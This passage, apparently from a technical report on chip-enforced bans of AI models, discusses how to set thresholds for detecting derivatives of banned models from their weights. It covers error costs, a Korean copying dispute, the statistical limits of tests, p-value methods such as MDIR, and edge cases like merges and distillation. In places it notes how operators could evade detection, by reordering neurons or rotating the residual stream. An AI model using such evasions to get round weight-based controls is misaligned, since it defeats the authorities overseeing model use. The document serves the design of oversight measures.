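If the chip misses a derivative of a banned model, the operator can keep running it, because the same weights will get about the same score at every restart. If the chip flags an unrelated model, a lawful service stays offline until someone clears the model, and every other chip with the same rule blocks it too. When the chip instead allows only licensed models, a false match lets an unlicensed model run and a missed match blocks a licensed one. Hashes can do this check with practically no false matches,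 however, so thresholds matter mainly for bans.

If the authority can put a cost on each error, refusing is the cheaper choice when

(chance that the model is banned) × (cost of a miss) > (chance that it is not) × (cost of a false alarm)

Suppose one load in 10,000 involves a banned model, and a miss does 1,000 times as much harm as a false alarm. The chip should then refuse at any score that is at least ten times as likely for a derivative as for an unrelated model. If the two errors are equally harmful, the score has to be 10,000 times as likely. Either way, the authority needs to know how often unrelated models get high scores.

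### A false alarm in South Korea

In January 2026, a company that had not measured this accused a rival of copying a model. Seokhyun Ko, the head of Sionic AI, wrote that Upstage's Solar Open 100B derived from GLM-4.5-Air, a model by the Chinese company Zhipu AI. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, his evidence was a 96.8% similarity between some of the gains in the two models' normalization layers.

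The next day, Upstage's chief executive, Sung Hoon Kim, presented training logs and saved copies of the model to about 70 people from industry and government, Digital Today reported. He said a model trained "from scratch" may borrow architectural ideas but not another model's trained weights. He also pointed out that the compared section made up only about 0.0004% of the model, Asia Business Daily reported. That is roughly 400,000 of 100 billion weights.

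Sionic AI then reconsidered its evidence in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, which gives the similarity as 0.99. The report explains that these gains are mostly positive in many models, so any two lists of them point in roughly the same direction. For example, if the gains in two unrelated models average 0.5 and typically differ from that average by 0.05, their cosine similarity is about 0.5²/(0.5² + 0.05²), or 0.99. Sionic AI concluded that the score must be compared with the scores of other pairs of models. A chip that refused any model scoring above 0.95 on this measure would have blocked Upstage's model.

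### What small tests can prove

Testing a method on pairs of unrelated networks estimates how often it wrongly reports a match, but the number of pairs limits how low an error rate the test can establish. If the method wrongly flags a share p of unrelated pairs, its chance of making no errors in n independent pairs is (1 - p)^n. A test with no errors rules out, at 95% confidence, any p for which this chance is below 5%, which means any p above about 3/n.

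AWM raised no false alarms in 90 unrelated pairs, but its false positive rate could still be as high as 3.3%. TrFP raised none in 672 pairs, so its rate could be as high as 0.45%.

Both limits are optimistic because the pairs are not independent. Each of AWM's 20 models appears in nine pairs. Using each model only once would give ten pairs, and finding no errors in ten pairs is consistent with an error rate of up to 26%. If the models within each of TrFP's seven families behave alike, the 672 pairs amount to only 21 comparisons between families, which raises the limit to 13%. The true limits probably lie between these figures and the optimistic ones.

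The same arithmetic applies to misses. AWM caught all 60 derivatives in its test, but it could still miss up to 5% of similar ones. The test included only ten pruned models, so for those alone it could miss up to 26%.

Some common statistics don't show how small the tests are. Zeng and colleagues report AWM's true positive rate at a false positive rate of 1%, but one false positive in 90 pairs is already 1.1%. The reported figure is therefore the true positive rate at a threshold that gives no false positives in the test.

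They also report scores in standard deviations above the average for unrelated pairs. Converting these to probabilities with a bell curve would be a mistake, because high scores can be far more common than the curve implies. The highest score for an unrelated pair, 1.5% for two generations of OpenLLaMA, is about four standard deviations above the average. On a bell curve, a score that high would occur about once in 30,000 pairs, but it occurred in a test of 90 pairs.

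Testing alone can't establish the very low error rates that a widely used chip would need. Showing that a rate is below one in a million would require testing three million independent pairs of models, or six million separately trained models, without an error.

### From error rates to refusals per day

Suppose the chips in one country load models unrelated to any on the banned list 100,000 times a day. The number of false alarms depends on both the error rate and the length of the list, because each chip compares every model it loads with every entry.

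| False positive rate per comparison | False alarms per day, one banned model | False alarms per day, 50 banned models |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3% | 3,300 | About 81,000 |
| 0.45% | 450 | About 20,000 |
| 0.01% | 10 | About 500 |
| One in a million | 0.1 | 5 |

The last column assumes that errors against different banned models are independent.

Even a fairly low false-positive rate can make most refusals wrong if banned models are rare. If operators also try to load a banned model ten times a day, and the chips catch every attempt, a false-positive rate of 0.45% with one model on the list gives 460 refusals a day, of which only ten, or about 2%, are correct.

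A test of stored weights gives the same answer every time it checks the same model, so the false alarms would fall repeatedly on the same models. If the 100,000 loads involve 1,000 different models, a rate of 0.45% means that four or five of them would never run. Those models might be obscure, or one of them might account for a tenth of all loads and cause 10,000 refusals a day. The authority could add the hash of each wrongly blocked model to a list of exceptions. But a fine-tuned copy would have a different hash, so chips would probably refuse it.

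Requiring two different methods to agree might remove these errors, though repeating the same test doesn't. If their errors were independent, two methods with a rate of 0.45% each would both flag 0.002% of unrelated models, or two loads a day. The real gain would probably be smaller because some models, such as successive ones from the same developer, may look similar under both methods.

### Probabilities from shuffled neurons

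Some methods don't need millions of test pairs because they calculate how closely unrelated models should match by chance. They return a p-value, which is the probability of getting a match at least as close as the observed one if the two models had started training from independent random weights. If the p-values are valid, the false positive rate is no higher than the threshold, so a chip that refuses models with p-values below one in a million will wrongly flag at most one unrelated pair in a million.

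An authority can therefore choose the threshold from the number of false alarms it will accept. With 100,000 loads a day and 50 banned models, chips make 1.8 billion comparisons a year. To keep the expected number of false alarms to at most one a year, chips should refuse a load only when the p-value is below about 5 × 10^-10.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* gets its p-values from the arbitrary order of a network's neurons. Training starts from random numbers, and common training algorithms treat all the neurons in a layer alike, so every order is equally likely. The main tests pair the neurons of one model with those of the other to maximize their total similarity, then check whether paired neurons are in the same positions.

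If two networks with three hidden neurons have separate origins, all six ways of pairing their neurons are equally likely, so the positions all match by chance one time in six. For a layer of 11,008 neurons, the chance is one in 10^39,713. The tests measure the correlation between the positions in each block rather than requiring a perfect match. They then convert each correlation to a p-value and combine the p-values into one.

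A simpler test in the paper measures the distance between two models' weights, then repeats the measurement with shuffled copies of one model. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1%. A chip would need about a million shuffles to reach a p-value of one in a million.

The proof requires that one model's starting weights had no preferred order and that its training didn't depend on the neurons' positions. The widely used Adam algorithm satisfies the second condition, but a method that set neurons' learning rates by position would not. The proof holds regardless of how the other model was made, so a dishonest developer can't invalidate the false positive rate.

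The researchers tested all 210 pairs of 21 models with the Llama-7B architecture. The 69 related pairs all got p-values below 2 × 10^-308, about the smallest number the software could store. The researchers also trained two OLMo models on the same data, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data. Four tests at four stages of training gave 16 p-values between 0.03 and 0.93, much as chance would predict, so training on the same data didn't make the models look related.

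Reordering the neurons defeats these tests, but another test in the paper still works. It pairs the neurons of the two models twice, once using activations from the gate matrix and once using those from the up matrix. An operator who moves a neuron has to move its weights in both matrices, so the two pairings still agree if one model is derived from the other. If the models are unrelated, the pairings should agree only by chance. The test still recognized a derivative of Llama-2-7B after the researchers replaced a feed-forward layer with one twice as wide, trained from scratch to imitate the original. They repeated this for each of the 32 layers.

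The paper doesn't prove that this test returns true p-values. The test's results for the 141 unrelated pairs were spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be, but 141 pairs are too few to show whether results below one in a million are that rare.

### MDIR

Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, describe a method called MDIR, which can often recognize a derivative from its embedding matrix alone:

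1. It keeps the embeddings of tokens that both models' vocabularies contain.
2. It finds the rotation that best maps one model's embeddings onto the other's.
3. It uses the Hungarian algorithm to find the reordering closest to that rotation.
4. It adds up the entries of the rotation matrix at the positions where the reordering has a 1. The total, c, equals the model's width, n, if one model is an exact or reordered copy of the other.
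5. It calculates p = n! × e^(-c²/2).

The exponential approximates the chance that a random rotation would reach c for one particular order. Multiplying by n! accounts for step 3 picking the best of all possible orders.

In one test, Zhang and Goldstein discarded the embeddings of Qwen2.5-0.5B, gave the model a different vocabulary, and trained it on 12 billion tokens. The model's width is 896, and c reached 325.9. Multiplying 896!, which is about 10^2,258, by the exponential, which is about 10^-23,063, gives a p of about 10^-20,805.

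With such extreme values, the exact threshold hardly matters. For a width of 896, p falls below 1 when c reaches 102.0 and below one in a million when c reaches 102.1. On LeafBench, every threshold from 0.001 down to 10^-125,105 separated related from unrelated models perfectly. MDIR gave a p-value of 10^-6,918 when comparing Llama-3.2-1B with Llama-3.1-8B, although AWM had barely distinguished Llama-3.2-1B from unrelated models. When the researchers added noise as large as the embeddings to Llama-3.2-3B, c fell only from 3,072 to 3,048, while the model's MMLU score dropped to 26%, close to guessing.

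If an operator has applied a general rotation to the residual stream, no reordering will be close to it, and the embedding test may find nothing. Zhang and Goldstein then apply the rotation from step 2 to the attention matrices and look for a match there.

MDIR's p-values assume that the rotation between two unrelated models is completely random, which is a stronger assumption than p-values from shuffled neurons require. Zhang and Goldstein prove this when one model's embeddings are still random numbers. Training preserves the property if the algorithm treats all directions alike, but the common AdamW algorithm scales each weight's updates separately. Zhang and Goldstein expect the effect to be small and cite MDIR's strong results in practice. But AdamW might line up unrelated models' embeddings with the coordinate axes, which would make the rotation between them look more like a reordering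 than it would by chance. A p-value of 10^-20,805 is overwhelming evidence against a random rotation, but a specification shouldn't treat it as the actual probability of a false alarm.

### Cases to settle before setting a threshold

A p-value doesn't determine which pairs of models should count as related, because it doesn't show how much of a model someone copied or which model came first.

**Merged models** may get only a small part of their weights from a banned model. Suppose a developer averages three derivatives of the same base model, and one of the derivatives is banned. An inspector can subtract the base model's weights and compare the changes that remain. If the three parents' changes are equally large and unrelated, the merged model's changes have a cosine similarity of 1/√3, or 0.58, with those of each parent. If the developer instead merges two such models and the banned one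 contributes only a tenth, the similarity with the banned model's changes is 0.11. The inspector can't choose a threshold until the rule specifies how large a contribution from a banned model counts.

**Successive generations** are difficult because developers don't always disclose whether a new model started from the old one's weights. Zhang and Goldstein say it is unclear from the technical report whether Qwen2.5-7B was trained further from Qwen2-7B. If it was, a ban on descendants of Qwen2-7B should cover it, and a test set that labels the pair as unrelated would record a correct match as a false alarm. FNF's high score for two generations of Qwen counts as a correct match only if the rule covers a developer's whole product line. A ban should list specific base models, each with a reference copy, instead of a brand name.

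**Reused parts** can produce a strong match even if most of a model is new. In the 6.7-billion-weight example model, the embedding matrix holds about 2% of the weights. If a developer copied only that matrix and left it mostly unchanged, MDIR would produce overwhelming evidence of copying. A rule could require that a minimum share of the weights, such as 10%, come from the banned model, instead of relying only on the strength of the match.

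An inspector applying such a rule has to compare the models part by part. *Independence Tests for Language Models* reports matches between Mistral-7B and some parts of StripedHyena-Nous-7B, including its embeddings and some attention matrices. It also traces the blocks of Llama-3.2-3B to those of Llama-3.1-8B. In the smaller model's first block, the 8,192 remaining feed-forward neurons appear to come from all over the larger model's layer of 14,336.

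**Shared starting weights** can make two models match even if neither developer copied a trained model. Zhang and Goldstein trained four small models, using two random seeds and two datasets. Models matched only if they had the same seed, whether or not their data was the same. The researchers count models with the same seed as related, but a ban on altered copies wouldn't cover them. Such matches between companies are probably rare, because both would need the same seed and very similar architectures and software.

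**Distilled models** learn from a teacher's outputs, but their weights depend on how the student began.

| Student's starting weights | Whose weights it matches | Would a weight-based ban on the teacher stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| New random numbers | Nobody's | No |
| A different base model | That base model's | No |
| Some of the teacher's own weights | The teacher's | Yes, if enough of them remain recognizable |

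*Independence Tests for Language Models* counts a student trained from new random weights as independent of its teacher, because the two share no weights. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B started from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, so an inspector would detect it when enforcing a ban on Llama but not a ban on its DeepSeek teacher. The test for reordered models gave a value of about 10^-63 for GPT-2 and DistilGPT2, which suggests that DistilGPT2 inherited some of GPT-2's weights. An inspector therefore can't predict the test result from the word "distilled" in a model's name.

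Tang and colleagues group distilled models with the base models they started from. This labeling is right for a ban on inherited weights. If a ban also covers models trained only on another model's answers, lowering the threshold won't help, and the authority would need other evidence, such as training records.
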